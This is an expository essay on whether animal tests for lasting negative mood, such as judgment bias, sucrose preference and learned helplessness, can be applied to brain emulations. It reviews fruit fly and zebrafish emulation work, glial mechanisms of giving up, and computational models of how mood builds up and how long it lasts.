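# Testing brain emulations for lasting negative mood: judgment bias, anhedonia and learned helplessness

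## What negative mood is and what a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. Modelers usually connect it to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Whether such a model could feel anything is unsettled. If it could, its operators would have reason to worry about lasting negative mood as well as momentary pain, because a subject can be in a poor state for weeks without showing distress at any given moment. Animal welfare scientists and psychiatrists already face this problem with living animals and have developed tests meant to detect such moods.

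The tests fall into three families. Judgment bias tests train an animal to associate one cue with something good and another with something worse, then measure whether it expects a good or a bad outcome from an ambiguous cue between the two. Anhedonia is reduced pleasure in, or reduced pursuit of, things that were once rewarding. Tests for it measure how much an animal still takes or works for a reward; the best known offers a choice between sugar water and plain water. Helplessness and forced swim tests measure how readily an animal gives up trying to escape something unpleasant. Researchers designed nearly all of these tests for living animals, most often rats and mice. Applying them to an emulation raises questions about what the tests measure and what an emulation is.

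### Emotion, mood and pain

Any affective state has a valence, which is how positive or negative it is, and a level of arousal, which is how activated the subject is. Panic and gloom both have negative valence, but panic is high in arousal and gloom is low.

Emotions and moods differ mainly in how long they last and what they are about. *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch* (2017) describes emotions as intense, short-lived reactions to particular stimuli, and mood as a state that lasts days or weeks and reflects the combined impact of many events. *Mood effects on semantic processes*, a paper on humans, similarly describes mood as a mild, diffuse background state that rarely concerns a particular object or person, though an earlier event may have set it off.

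These descriptions rely on human experience, and a rat cannot say what its state is about. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, therefore define affective states by what an animal will work for. A reward is anything it will work to get, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Punishers, missing rewards and cues that predict either of these induce negative affect. A single such event produces a short emotion-like state, while events that accumulate shape a longer mood-like state. The definition applies to any animal that can work for things, including many invertebrates, and its wording would not exclude an emulation. It may be too broad for some purposes, since a simple program that learns from numerical rewards could also meet the behavioral part of it. Paul and Mendl do not claim that meeting the definition shows that anything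 is felt.

Lasting negative mood can occur without acute pain, so checking only for pain responses can miss it. A rat that catches its foot in a cage door squeals, pulls the foot back and licks it. The cause is obvious, a painkiller would help, and within the hour the rat may be eating and exploring as usual. Another rat has spent a month in a bare cage where the bedding is often wet and the lights come on at odd hours. Nothing is hurting it at the moment, but it leaves treats it used to take and hangs back from an unfamiliar dish. No single event accounts for this, and a painkiller would probably change nothing.

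### What an observer can measure

*Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* (2025) lists four components of emotion that researchers can measure in animals: neural activity, bodily physiology such as heart rate and stress hormones, cognition such as biased judgment, and behavior such as posture, facial expression and calls. Researchers generally accept a fifth component, conscious feeling, which they can access only in humans. They infer the cognitive component from an animal's choices, so in practice they observe only behavior, physiology and neural activity.

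An emulation changes which components of mood are easy to measure. In a living rat, neural activity is the hardest to record, and any recording covers a small part of the brain. In an emulation, the operator can in principle read every variable at every time step. Physiology can be harder to measure, because an emulated rat, unlike a living one, has a heart rate only if someone has modeled a heart. Feeling can't be measured directly in either.

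Researchers have dealt with that last gap partly through vocabulary. Many write of "anxiety-like" or "fear-like" states, using the suffix to show that they take no position on experience. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further, writing of "survival circuits" in animals and keeping the word "emotion" for humans. Jaak Panksepp, who mapped emotional behavior by stimulating regions deep in the mammalian brain, believed that activity in those regions is the foundation of felt emotion in both humans and other mammals. The dispute is more about whether feeling accompanies these states than about whether the states exist. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (2013) discusses moods as dispositions that shape an animal's decisions, which they can do without being conscious. "Negative mood" can be used in this restricted sense, for a lasting state that changes what its bearer does.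 A test can then detect the state without settling whether it is felt.

### Why the tests are hard to check

Researchers commonly judge such a test by three standards. Face validity is how closely it resembles the human condition. A rat that ignores sugar water, for example, looks something like a depressed person who no longer enjoys meals. Predictive validity is how well the test predicts something outside itself, which in psychiatry has often meant that drugs that help depressed patients also shift the animals' scores. Construct validity is how well the test measures the state it is said to measure. This standard matters most here and is the hardest to meet, since a test can have face validity and respond to the right drugs while actually measuring appetite, fatigue or memory.

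Researchers can check a new test of emotion in people against what the subjects say they feel. Paul and Mendl note that self-report is often regarded as the gold standard for human emotion, despite its known limits, and that its absence affects almost every part of animal research. Animal researchers have to rely on comparisons with people instead. They can look for the outward signs that accompany reported feelings in people, or put animals in situations that would be expected to produce a negative state in people and see whether the test detects a difference.

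Both methods assume part of what they are supposed to establish. If rats score the same as unstressed rats after a month of mild stress, the test may be insensitive or the stress may not have lowered their mood, and there is no independent measure of mood to settle which. Species differences make this worse. Paul and Mendl point out that a human may be frightened in an unfamiliar place on a dark night, while a rat, being nocturnal, is more likely to be frightened by bright light. An experimenter who copied the human situation too literally would stress the wrong group. The usual remedy is to use several tests that make different demands on the animal and see whether they agree. Agreement helps, but it cannot fully replace an independent measure of mood, because tests validated against the same stressful treatments can share the same mistake.

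All of these uncertainties would also apply to an emulated rat, along with a further one about whether the model reproduces the rat. Researchers can at least check the further one by comparing the emulation's results on the same test with those of living rats, ideally including the animal whose brain supplied the data, tested before the scan. A close match would support the claim that the model is faithful, but it would not be evidence that the test measures mood in either the emulation or the living rats.

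### Emulation and simulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes them, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework. A simulation reproduces its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

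The distinction matters for mood tests. A programmer could train a simulated rat to turn down sugar water as often as a depressed-looking rat does, but the matching score would be evidence of little besides the training. If an emulation turns down sugar water and nobody tuned it to do so, the cause may be the same as in the rat.

How much a model must contain to count as an emulation is partly a matter of convention. On the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which accompanies their report, Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "minimal brain emulation". It must cover approximately all of the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to one another), represent diverse cell types, use at least simple point-like neurons, and run at the timescale of individual spikes. The threshold for "whole brain" is 90 percent of neurons in the report,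 but 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume on the website. A model that meets the minimum is a candidate emulation, and how faithful it is is a separate, quantitative question. The website's list omits plasticity (change in connections through experience) and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin on whole circuits), so a model might qualify as a brain emulation without having any means of sustaining a mood.

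### The state of the work in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of September 2025, whole-brain emulation had made meaningful progress only in small organisms. Complete connectomes, or synapse-level wiring diagrams, existed for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. No one had recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any brain at once; the closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the roundworm. Models of the worm reproduced basic behaviors in a closed loop with a simulated body. Most models in the field still left out neuromodulation. The report does not cover consciousness or ethics.

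Much of the recent attention has gone to the fruit fly, and much of that work starts from one model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between any two neurons, predicted neurotransmitters determine whether a connection excites or inhibits, and a single free parameter scales the strength of all connections. When the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, its feeding organ. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the team shuffled the connection strengths.

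The team then checked the model against living flies. They used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, and watched for the same proboscis movement. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of these produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of these produced it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This is probably where Futurism got its statement that the model predicted the fly's motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy, but the figure covers only one movement at one strength of stimulation. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis at all, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have been right 87 percent of the time, and the 10 correct predictions of movement out of 11 are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

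The model's resting condition is more informative about mood than its accuracy is. Every neuron has a baseline firing rate of zero, so the whole brain is silent without stimulation. Shiu and colleagues also leave out neuromodulation, and they suspect that this omission explains some of the wrong predictions.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, showed a version of this model driving a virtual body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result "a copy of a biological brain". *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited system. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, set things like speed and turning. The resulting movement changes what the body senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.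 The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects a given movement. The leg movements themselves come from controllers trained to imitate real flies, not from the brain model. Visual input reaches the brain model but has little effect yet on what the fly does.

Eon Systems also lists internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry, aroused or has recently learned something. A model that gives the same response whatever has happened to it before has no lasting mood for a test to detect. The embodied version was also hard for outsiders to check at first. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported at the time that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not the part that connects it to the body.

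A larger map followed on September 3, 2026, when researchers at Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus published the connectome of a male fly. According to Google Research, it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Unlike earlier whole-brain models, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. Gizmodo reported that within days people online had the map "playing" video games such as Doom and Super Mario 64, and that some onlookers began to worry about torturing a virtual fly.

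The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and reports that most of those he could trace to a source do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in his title, which appears to play a virtual-reality rhythm game, was overtrained on one music track, makes little use of what it sees, and fails on other tracks. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself with the methods used for artificial neural networks. In these projects, the fly's wiring has little to do with the performance. A connectome also gives only the number of synapses between neurons, so the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell have to come from elsewhere. According to The Transmitter, researchers have documented mismatches between anatomical wiring and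 functional connections in flies and roundworms.

Mineault also states without qualification that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points support the narrower claim that the demonstrations provide very little information about flies, whatever one thinks about consciousness. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient but is still uneasy, and asks what habits people will bring to a connectome taken from a cat.

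In more careful work on the nerve cord, *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes activating descending neurons one after another in a simulated nerve cord, finding the one that drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly, and pruning the network to a rhythm-generating circuit of three cells. This improves our understanding of how a fly walks. But like feeding and grooming, a walking rhythm can be checked within seconds of simulated time and requires no memory of the previous week.

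The mood tests have their longest record in rodents, but rodent emulation is much further off. Eon told The Decoder's readers to expect a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, by early 2028. In late 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimeter and held about 120,000 neurons. Projects then under way aimed for 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole brain. Given those figures, Eon's date looks very optimistic.

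## What an emulation must contain before a mood test means anything

Researchers who give a rat a mood test assume that the rat can enter a state that lasts for days and act on it. This needs checking in an emulation, because its builders chose what to include and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. Five components matter most for these tests: synaptic plasticity, neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), stress hormones, and a body with senses and actions. If one is missing, the test may fail outright, which is easy to notice, or it may run smoothly and produce a normal-looking score even though the model could not have produced any other.

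### What each missing component would do to a test

Judgment bias tests begin with training, so they need plasticity. An emulation with fixed synapses cannot learn that one tone means food and another means a shock, so it would obviously fail at the training stage. But if the animal learned the tones before the scan, its emulation could respond correctly from the preserved connections, and the test would appear to work.

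Sucrose preference is a riskier test, because a rat needs little training to like sugar. An emulated rat with fixed synapses might keep choosing sugar water after a month of bad treatment because the month left no trace in its connections. Failure to learn does not prove that an emulation lacks plasticity. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* cites some studies in which living larvae seemed poor at learning associations and others in which they learned them, so an emulated larva that cannot learn the cues may be a faithful copy of a living larva that couldn't learn them.

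Diffusing neuromodulators such as norepinephrine, serotonin and dopamine account for a large part of the neural activity that wiring alone cannot explain, according to *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025). A model that treats a dopamine neuron as an ordinary excitatory cell keeps the neuron's connections but loses its influence on the wider circuit. Mood test scores could then be wrong in either direction. The emulation might keep a healthy preference for sugar whatever happened to it, or it might look anhedonic from the start, never working for a reward because nothing in it drives the effort.

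Stress hormones act over hours to weeks, which makes them a likely link between many small events and a lasting mood. Prolonged treatment with glucocorticoids, the main stress hormones, lowers sucrose preference in mice. It also makes them give up sooner in the forced swim test and the tail suspension test, which measures how long a mouse struggles when hung by its tail. An emulation without these hormones lacks one of the main ways stress affects the brain, so weeks of simulated stress may not change its test scores.

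The body matters because each of these tests ends in an action. A sugar test needs taste, drinking and probably signals from the gut. A helplessness test needs a threat the subject can sense, a way to escape it, and circuits that detect whether the subject's actions make a difference. In rats, some of these circuits lie in the prefrontal cortex. A poorly modeled body can also produce scores that don't reflect the state of the brain model. Separately trained controllers move the legs of Eon's virtual fly, and legs controlled this way could walk briskly even if the brain model were sluggish.

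Most of the entries below follow from what a subject has to do in each test, but those for futile swimming are based on direct experiments.

| Test | Plasticity | Neuromodulators | Glia | Stress hormones | Body and senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment bias | Needed to learn the cues | Probably needed for a state to shift the choice | Unknown | Needed if the stressor works through them | Senses that separate the cues, and two distinct responses |
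| Sucrose preference | Needed for past stress to leave a trace in the connections | Probably needed | Unknown | Lower the preference in mice | Taste, thirst, drinking, gut signals |
| Working for a reward | Needed to learn the action | Needed, especially dopamine | Unknown | Probably relevant | An action that costs effort |
| Learned helplessness | Needed to carry the experience to a new situation | Needed, especially serotonin | Possibly needed | Probably relevant | A threat and a way to escape it |
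| Forced swim and tail suspension | Less important within one session | Probably needed | Active in mice, role unproven | Increase giving up in mice | Muscles, fatigue, contact with water or restraint |
| Futile swimming in larval zebrafish | Less important within one trial | Norepinephrine needed | Needed for normal giving up | Increase giving up | A scene that responds to swimming |

### Giving up in larval zebrafish

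Builders of emulations might be most tempted to leave out glia, since neurons control movement. Larval zebrafish show what an emulation without glia could miss. They are also a realistic candidate for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have imaged several whole larval brains at synaptic resolution and were proofreading the wiring in 2025.

A larval fish tends to swim along with moving scenery, which keeps it in place in a current. To use this tendency, experimenters hold the larva's head still and project stripes that drift forward beneath it. In the "closed loop" condition, each swim makes the stripes slip backward, as they would if the fish had moved ahead. In the "open loop" condition, the stripes keep drifting forward no matter what the fish does. The fish first swims harder, then stops, often for tens of seconds.

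Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, traced this stop to a circuit that includes glial cells called astroglia. When swims fail, a group of hindbrain neurons releases norepinephrine. The astroglia's internal calcium rises as they add up this signal over time, and they then activate neurons that suppress swimming.

Chen and colleagues found that astroglia, which do not fire electrical impulses, signal to the swim-suppressing neurons by releasing ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, which activates the neurons. This part of the pathway does not run through synapses, so a wiring diagram would not show it.

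To test whether the glial step was necessary, the team bred fish whose astroglia carried an extra pump that removes calcium. These fish spent less time passive in open loop but otherwise behaved like their siblings. A drug that blocks the receptors through which astroglia detect norepinephrine also reduced passivity, in 14 fish compared with 16 untreated ones, and left the early burst of harder swimming intact. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also reduced passivity without changing how often the fish struggled. The drugs could have acted on other cells, but the pump was confined to astroglia and it reduced passivity too.

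A neuron-only emulation of this fish could therefore fail to give up, no matter what state it was in. Its norepinephrine neurons would fire when swimming failed, and it would swim harder, but then it might keep going. It might still give up occasionally, since caffeine did not remove all activity in the swim-suppressing neurons. Either caffeine's block was incomplete or something else can also activate those neurons.

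A test for mood should measure whether a lasting state changes how readily a fish stops swimming, since healthy fish also stop for half a minute. *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance* (Duque, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this with repeated trials of one minute of rest, one minute of closed loop and two minutes of open loop. Fish were counted as passive when they went more than ten seconds without swimming. After 48 hours in hydrocortisone, a stress hormone, fish were passive for more of the open-loop period than controls were (23 fish in each group). They were no more passive than controls in closed loop, which is evidence against general weakness as the cause.

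Ketamine, an anesthetic that also relieves depression in some patients, had the opposite effect. Fish briefly exposed to it and then left to recover in clean water gave up less than controls, and still did 24 hours later. It also brought hydrocortisone-treated fish back to about the level of controls. During exposure, ketamine caused a large release of norepinephrine and a calcium rise in the astroglia that lasted over 20 minutes. Afterward, both the norepinephrine neurons and the astroglia responded less to failed swims. Activating the astroglia directly for half an hour, without ketamine, also reduced later passivity, although some fish hardly changed.

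An emulation without astroglia would behave much like a fish just after successful antidepressant treatment. Someone comparing its score with published data would conclude that it was coping unusually well.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond fish. Duque and colleagues recorded astrocytes, the mouse's counterpart to these cells, in eight mice during the tail suspension test. Calcium rose as the mice struggled and peaked as they went still. But the recordings came from a part of the cortex chosen because it is easy to reach and receives plenty of norepinephrine, and nobody has identified the mouse counterpart of the fish's swim-suppressing region. The result shows that astrocytes are active as the mice go still, but not that they cause the stillness. Duque and colleagues also note that researchers generally do not regard the forced swim test and similar tests as models of depression.

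Even in zebrafish, giving up has more than one cause. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes slightly older larvae that become immobile after shocks they cannot escape. The ventral habenula, a small brain region, is unusually active as these fish become passive. A neuron-only emulation might become passive after inescapable shock but never give up on futile swimming, so one helplessness test cannot replace another.

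Instead of simulating every astroglial cell, a modeler could add one slow variable that sums norepinephrine and excites the swim-suppressing neurons. That would probably restore the emulated animal's tendency to give up, but only because the modeler built it in. A better check is whether the animal gives up more after two simulated days of hydrocortisone, when nobody has tuned the model to produce that effect.

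An emulated fish also needs visual feedback from its movements. The only difference between closed and open loop is whether swimming changes what the fish sees, so an emulation whose movements don't affect its input is always in open loop. If its astroglia are modeled well, it should keep giving up because nothing it does changes what it sees. Providing this feedback does not require a detailed body. In some of these experiments, the fish did not move at all, and electrical signals in its tail controlled the scenery.

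### Judgment bias and helplessness in insects

Animals smaller than fish have also produced relevant results. In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila* (2018), Deakin, Mendl and colleagues trained fruit flies to approach an odor paired with sugar and avoid another paired with electric shock. They then shook some of the flies. Each fly chose between plain air and either the sugar odor, the shock odor or an equal mixture of the two. The shaken flies were significantly less likely than the others to approach the mixture.

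*Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* reports that honeybees put through a treatment meant to make them anxious were more likely to treat intermediate odors as signs of punishment. But a honeybee in this kind of test either responds or does not, and a bee that is merely less active will also respond less. *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test* deals with this by making bumblebees choose between two chambers. The bees learned that one color led to a high reward and another to a low reward, and then saw three colors in between. Bees that the experimenters had shaken or briefly trapped chose the high-reward chamber less often. Lower activity is a poor explanation for this, since both choices require the bee to move. According to the review *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, models of the choice process indicated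 that stressed bees gave a lower estimate of the chance of a high reward.

This still may not be mood. The shaking was brief and the choice came afterward, so a short emotion-like state would explain the results equally well. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* offers another explanation. An animal trained on two cues responds most strongly somewhere near the rewarded one and less strongly farther away. If an experience shifts this whole curve along the range of cues, responses to the intermediate cues change even though the animal's general expectations do not. A tester could check for this by adding cues on the far side of the rewarded one, where a shifted curve and more negative expectations can predict opposite changes. The evidence is also limited, since the review found only one judgment bias study in fruit flies, the one by Deakin and colleagues.

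The helplessness studies come closer to a lasting state. In *Flies Cope with Uncontrollable Stress by Learned Helplessness* (2013), Yang and colleagues heated flies whenever they stopped walking. Flies that could end the heat by walking again did so reliably. Flies that received heat regardless of what they did stopped responding to it, walked more slowly and rested more. In *Serotonin modulates a depression-like state in Drosophila responsive to lithium treatment* (2017), Ries and colleagues exposed flies to vibration over three days. The flies became less active and released less serotonin in the mushroom body, a brain region important for learning. Lithium, which psychiatrists use to treat mood disorders, counteracted the change in behavior.

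In *Repeated Failure in Reward Pursuit Alters Innate Drosophila Larval Behaviors*, experimenters repeatedly kept fly larvae from reaching something attractive until the larvae stopped pursuing it. The procedure involved no painful stimulus. Afterward the larvae moved more slowly, avoided light less and showed a weaker preference for sugar. Of the candidate molecules measured, octopamine, the insect counterpart of norepinephrine, changed most. Changes in both taste and vision suggest a general internal state, as one would expect of a mood. But fatigue would also slow the larvae, and a slow larva may score poorly on any preference test that requires crawling.

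These studies are useful for testing a fly emulation even if none of them shows mood. Living flies change their choices and activity after particular treatments, so a faithful emulation should change in the same way. Current whole-brain fly models are unlikely to do so because they lack neuromodulation and learning.

### When the result looks normal

A normal score may mean that the emulation is not in a negative mood, that it is in one but has no way of showing it, or that it cannot have moods. If it cannot have moods, its operators need not worry about lasting ones, although they would still have to consider momentary states. A hidden negative mood is the worst case, because the operators would be reassured by the score while the mood continued.

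Whether an emulation can carry a mood depends partly on how long events affect it. The operator can run two copies from the same starting point, give one an unexpected reward, and measure how long they differ. The comparison should use averages such as firing rates, transmitter levels and choices, because in many networks exact spike times diverge after any tiny disturbance. If the averages match again within a minute, that reward left nothing that could affect the emulation's mood the next day. Using a reward spares the emulation distress, but the test is incomplete because an emulation might retain the effects of good events and not of bad ones.

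To find out whether a mood could show in behavior, the operator can test the pathway backward from the behavior. In a similar experiment on living fish, Chen and colleagues used ultraviolet light to activate an inactive form of ATP, and these fish became passive sooner than fish not given the compound. In an emulation, the operator could briefly raise adenosine around the swim-suppressing neurons. If swimming stops, the last part of the pathway works, and the operator can then raise norepinephrine and see whether the astroglia respond. If any part of the pathway fails, a normal score cannot rule out a negative state upstream of the failure.

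It isn't always possible to tell whether an emulation lacks a mood or has one it can't express. In zebrafish, the astroglia keep a running total of failed swims and pass it on to the neurons that stop the fish, so leaving them out of an emulation would remove part of the state as well as its expression. The norepinephrine neurons would still respond to failure, and whether that response counts as a negative state depends on what one thinks the state consists of.

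### When the result looks abnormal

If an emulated rat turns down sugar or an emulated fish gives up too soon, it may be in a negative mood or its model may be faulty. The simplest check is to run an easier version of the task. Fish on hydrocortisone swam normally when swimming worked, but an emulation with a defective tail would swim badly whether it worked or not. A deficit that is present from the first moment and never varies with events looks more like a fault, unless the animal was already in a poor state when its brain was preserved. The operator can also vary the parameters that the biological data leave uncertain, because an abnormal score that appears only at one unlikely setting is weak evidence of mood.

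A simulated treatment can also help rule out a broken tail as the cause of an abnormal score. A broken tail is an unlikely cause if a simulated dose of ketamine returns the score to normal and the model reproduces the drug's known effects on norepinephrine and astroglia. This check only works if the model is detailed enough to simulate the drug.

A modeling fault can also cause a negative mood. Suppose a tester finds that an emulated fish keeps giving up because nobody connected its swimming to its surroundings. The fault is easy to repair, but until someone repairs it, the fish is in the same situation as a living fish whose every effort fails.

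## How mood builds up and how often a fast emulation must be checked

If an emulation can have moods, its operators need to know how quickly a low mood could develop and how long it would last, because infrequent checks could miss it. Most theories of how experiences add up to a mood start from the prediction error, the difference between the outcome a subject gets and the one it expected. A rat that expects two food pellets and finds one has a negative prediction error, even though it still gets food.

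### Happiness over minutes

The best-measured version covers only minutes. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner make 150 choices each between a sure sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

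happiness at trial t = baseline + Σ γ^(t−j) × (w₁ × sure reward + w₂ × expected value of gamble + w₃ × prediction error)

The sum runs over every trial j up to the current one. The weights w give the influence of each kind of event, and the forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. Prediction errors had more weight than expected values. The average γ was 0.61, so £1 won five trials earlier had 8 percent of the effect of £1 just won. Participants earned £28.51 on average but ended no happier than they began. A smartphone version with 18,420 people produced the same pattern.

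With γ at 0.61, an event loses almost two-thirds of its effect in two trials, which take about a minute at most. Other tasks give similar values, with an average of 0.67 in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* and 0.40 in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*. These experiments are good evidence about which events change happiness, but a state that fades within a minute is not a mood in the sense that matters for welfare.

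### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, extend the idea to longer periods, proposing that mood tracks whether rewards in general are getting better or worse. If an animal finds more fruit than it expected in one tree after another, its mood rises, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is. The animal therefore raises its expectations of all the trees faster than it would by learning about each one separately. A useful mood lasts only until the animal's expectations have caught up with the actual rewards.

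The same mechanism can keep a mood low. A low mood makes outcomes seem worse than they are, which causes more bad surprises and lowers the mood further. An animal that learns more slowly from bad outcomes than from good ones will also keep expecting too much and being disappointed.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from humans and covers short periods. Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune between two games with slot machines. Among those who rated themselves emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and losers preferred the ones they had played before the loss. The machines paid out at similar rates, so mood had apparently changed how good the rewards seemed. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, the effect of a similar win or loss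 on mood lasted to the end of the learning session. *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* reports that when brain recordings carried clearer prediction-error signals from a fast learning process, people's mood tended to be better four hours later. Clearer signals from a slow process predicted better mood 24 hours later. Mood may therefore have several timescales, and giving it a single one is a simplification.

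### The update rule

*Navigating Uncertainty* gives the rule that Eldar and Yael Niv used to model mood:

new mood = old mood + η × (prediction error − old mood)

Here η is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1 and mood starts at 0, a prediction error of −1 lowers it to −0.1, and a second one lowers it to −0.19. An outcome that matches expectations has a prediction error of 0 and brings mood a tenth of the way back to neutral. The published model also squeezes mood into the range between −1 and 1.

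Leaving that last step aside, the rule gives mood a time constant, which is the time an event's effect takes to fall to about 37 percent. When η is small, the time constant is roughly the time between events divided by η. With one event an hour and an η of 1/72, it is 72 hours, or three days. A low mood then takes about two days to halve and nine days to fall to 5 percent, if nothing else goes wrong. Low mood builds up at the same rate, so a run of equally bad surprises takes mood 63 percent of the way to its lowest point in three days. The three-day figure is an illustrative assumption, since the experiments above cover a day at most.

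In practice, a run of equally bad surprises is unlikely, because animals get used to their conditions. If conditions worsen and stay worse, and the animal's expectations adjust with a time constant of six days, the surprises gradually shrink. Its mood falls for about four days, reaches half the depth it would have reached if the surprises had stayed the same size, and is almost back to neutral within three weeks. Someone who first checked after a month would find a normal mood, even though conditions had not improved.

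### When mood follows conditions instead of surprises

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, Nettle and Bateson (2012) treat mood as a pair of adjustable thresholds, one for responding to signs of reward and one for responding to signs of danger. Many failures to find reward raise the first threshold, which gives a depressed mood, while many threats lower the second, which gives an anxious one. In their main account, mood roughly averages recent experience, so it should stay low for as long as conditions stay bad. They acknowledge that animals may also respond to whether conditions are improving or worsening, which would bring the account closer to the momentum theory.

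Nettle and Bateson's model also explains why mood should last. When all four outcomes of responding or not responding matter equally, an animal should react to a possible threat once the evidence ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that a threat is present. The evidence ratio is how much likelier the evidence is if the threat is real than if it isn't. Suppose the long-run value of p is 0.5 but yesterday it was 0.9. If yesterday's risk doesn't predict today's, the threshold stays at 1. If half of yesterday's deviation carries over, p today is 0.7 and the threshold drops to 0.43, so the animal should flee on much weaker evidence. The better today's risk predicts tomorrow's, the longer a mood should persist. A three-day time constant would suit an environment where about 72 percent of each day's deviation carries over to the next.

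An emulated animal would inherit the persistence of its moods from ancestors that lived in such a world. Its virtual enclosure might stay the same every day or change completely whenever someone edits a file, but neither would alter how long its moods last unless the emulation could learn to adjust this.

The two theories differ most clearly in what they predict under steady conditions. An operator could test them without causing distress, by permanently improving an emulated animal's food. The animal's mood should rise and then drift back if mood follows surprises, but rise and stay up if it follows average conditions.

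Paul and Mendl add that the feeling from each event settles slightly above or below where it started, and that the resulting mood acts as a prior expectation about what will happen next. Poor health should lower mood too, because a sick animal is worse at catching food and escaping danger. They say that animal research on whether surprises matter more than the events themselves is still at an early stage.

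### Evidence from animals

Camille Raoult, Julia Moser and Lorenz Gygax made the broadest attempt to test the surprise theory in animals, in *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch*. They collected 162 judgment bias tests from 95 studies and scored whether each treatment was likely to have repeatedly given the animals better or worse outcomes than they expected. If surprises drive mood, those treatments should have produced the predicted bias more often than the others. They produced it slightly less often, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

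This is only weak evidence against the theory. Only 18 of the tests had no mismatch, and the scoring ignored how intense a treatment was and how long it lasted, because many studies did not report these properly. It also counted drug treatments and inherited tendencies to depression as mismatches, although neither requires a surprising event. Raoult, Moser and Gygax think coarse scoring is the more likely explanation.

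Surprises during the test itself had a much clearer effect (p = 0.00007). Treatments meant to lower mood produced the predicted result less often when the test came as a relief. In some studies, animals that had been restrained judged ambiguous cues more positively than animals left alone. A brief pleasant check could therefore make an emulation in a poor state look well.

The feedback part of the momentum theory has mixed support. It predicts that low mood should increase disappointment and reduce elation. Clarkson, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, lowered the mood of mice by handling them by the tail. The mice then showed more disappointment but no less elation. In people, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, combined three gambling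 experiments with 1,026 participants and separated symptoms specific to depression from those specific to anxiety. Mood responded less strongly to prediction errors in people with more depression-specific symptoms, and more strongly in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms. The correlations were small, but they suggest that a depressed emulation might have a flat mood instead of one that spirals downward, so an operator who watched only for large swings could miss the depression.

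### The same mood on two clocks

All of these theories concern time as it passes for the brain. In an emulation, this can differ greatly from the time on the operator's clock.

| Emulated time | At 1,000 times real speed | At one-hundredth of real speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86 seconds | 100 days |
| 3 days (assumed time constant) | 4.3 minutes | 300 days |
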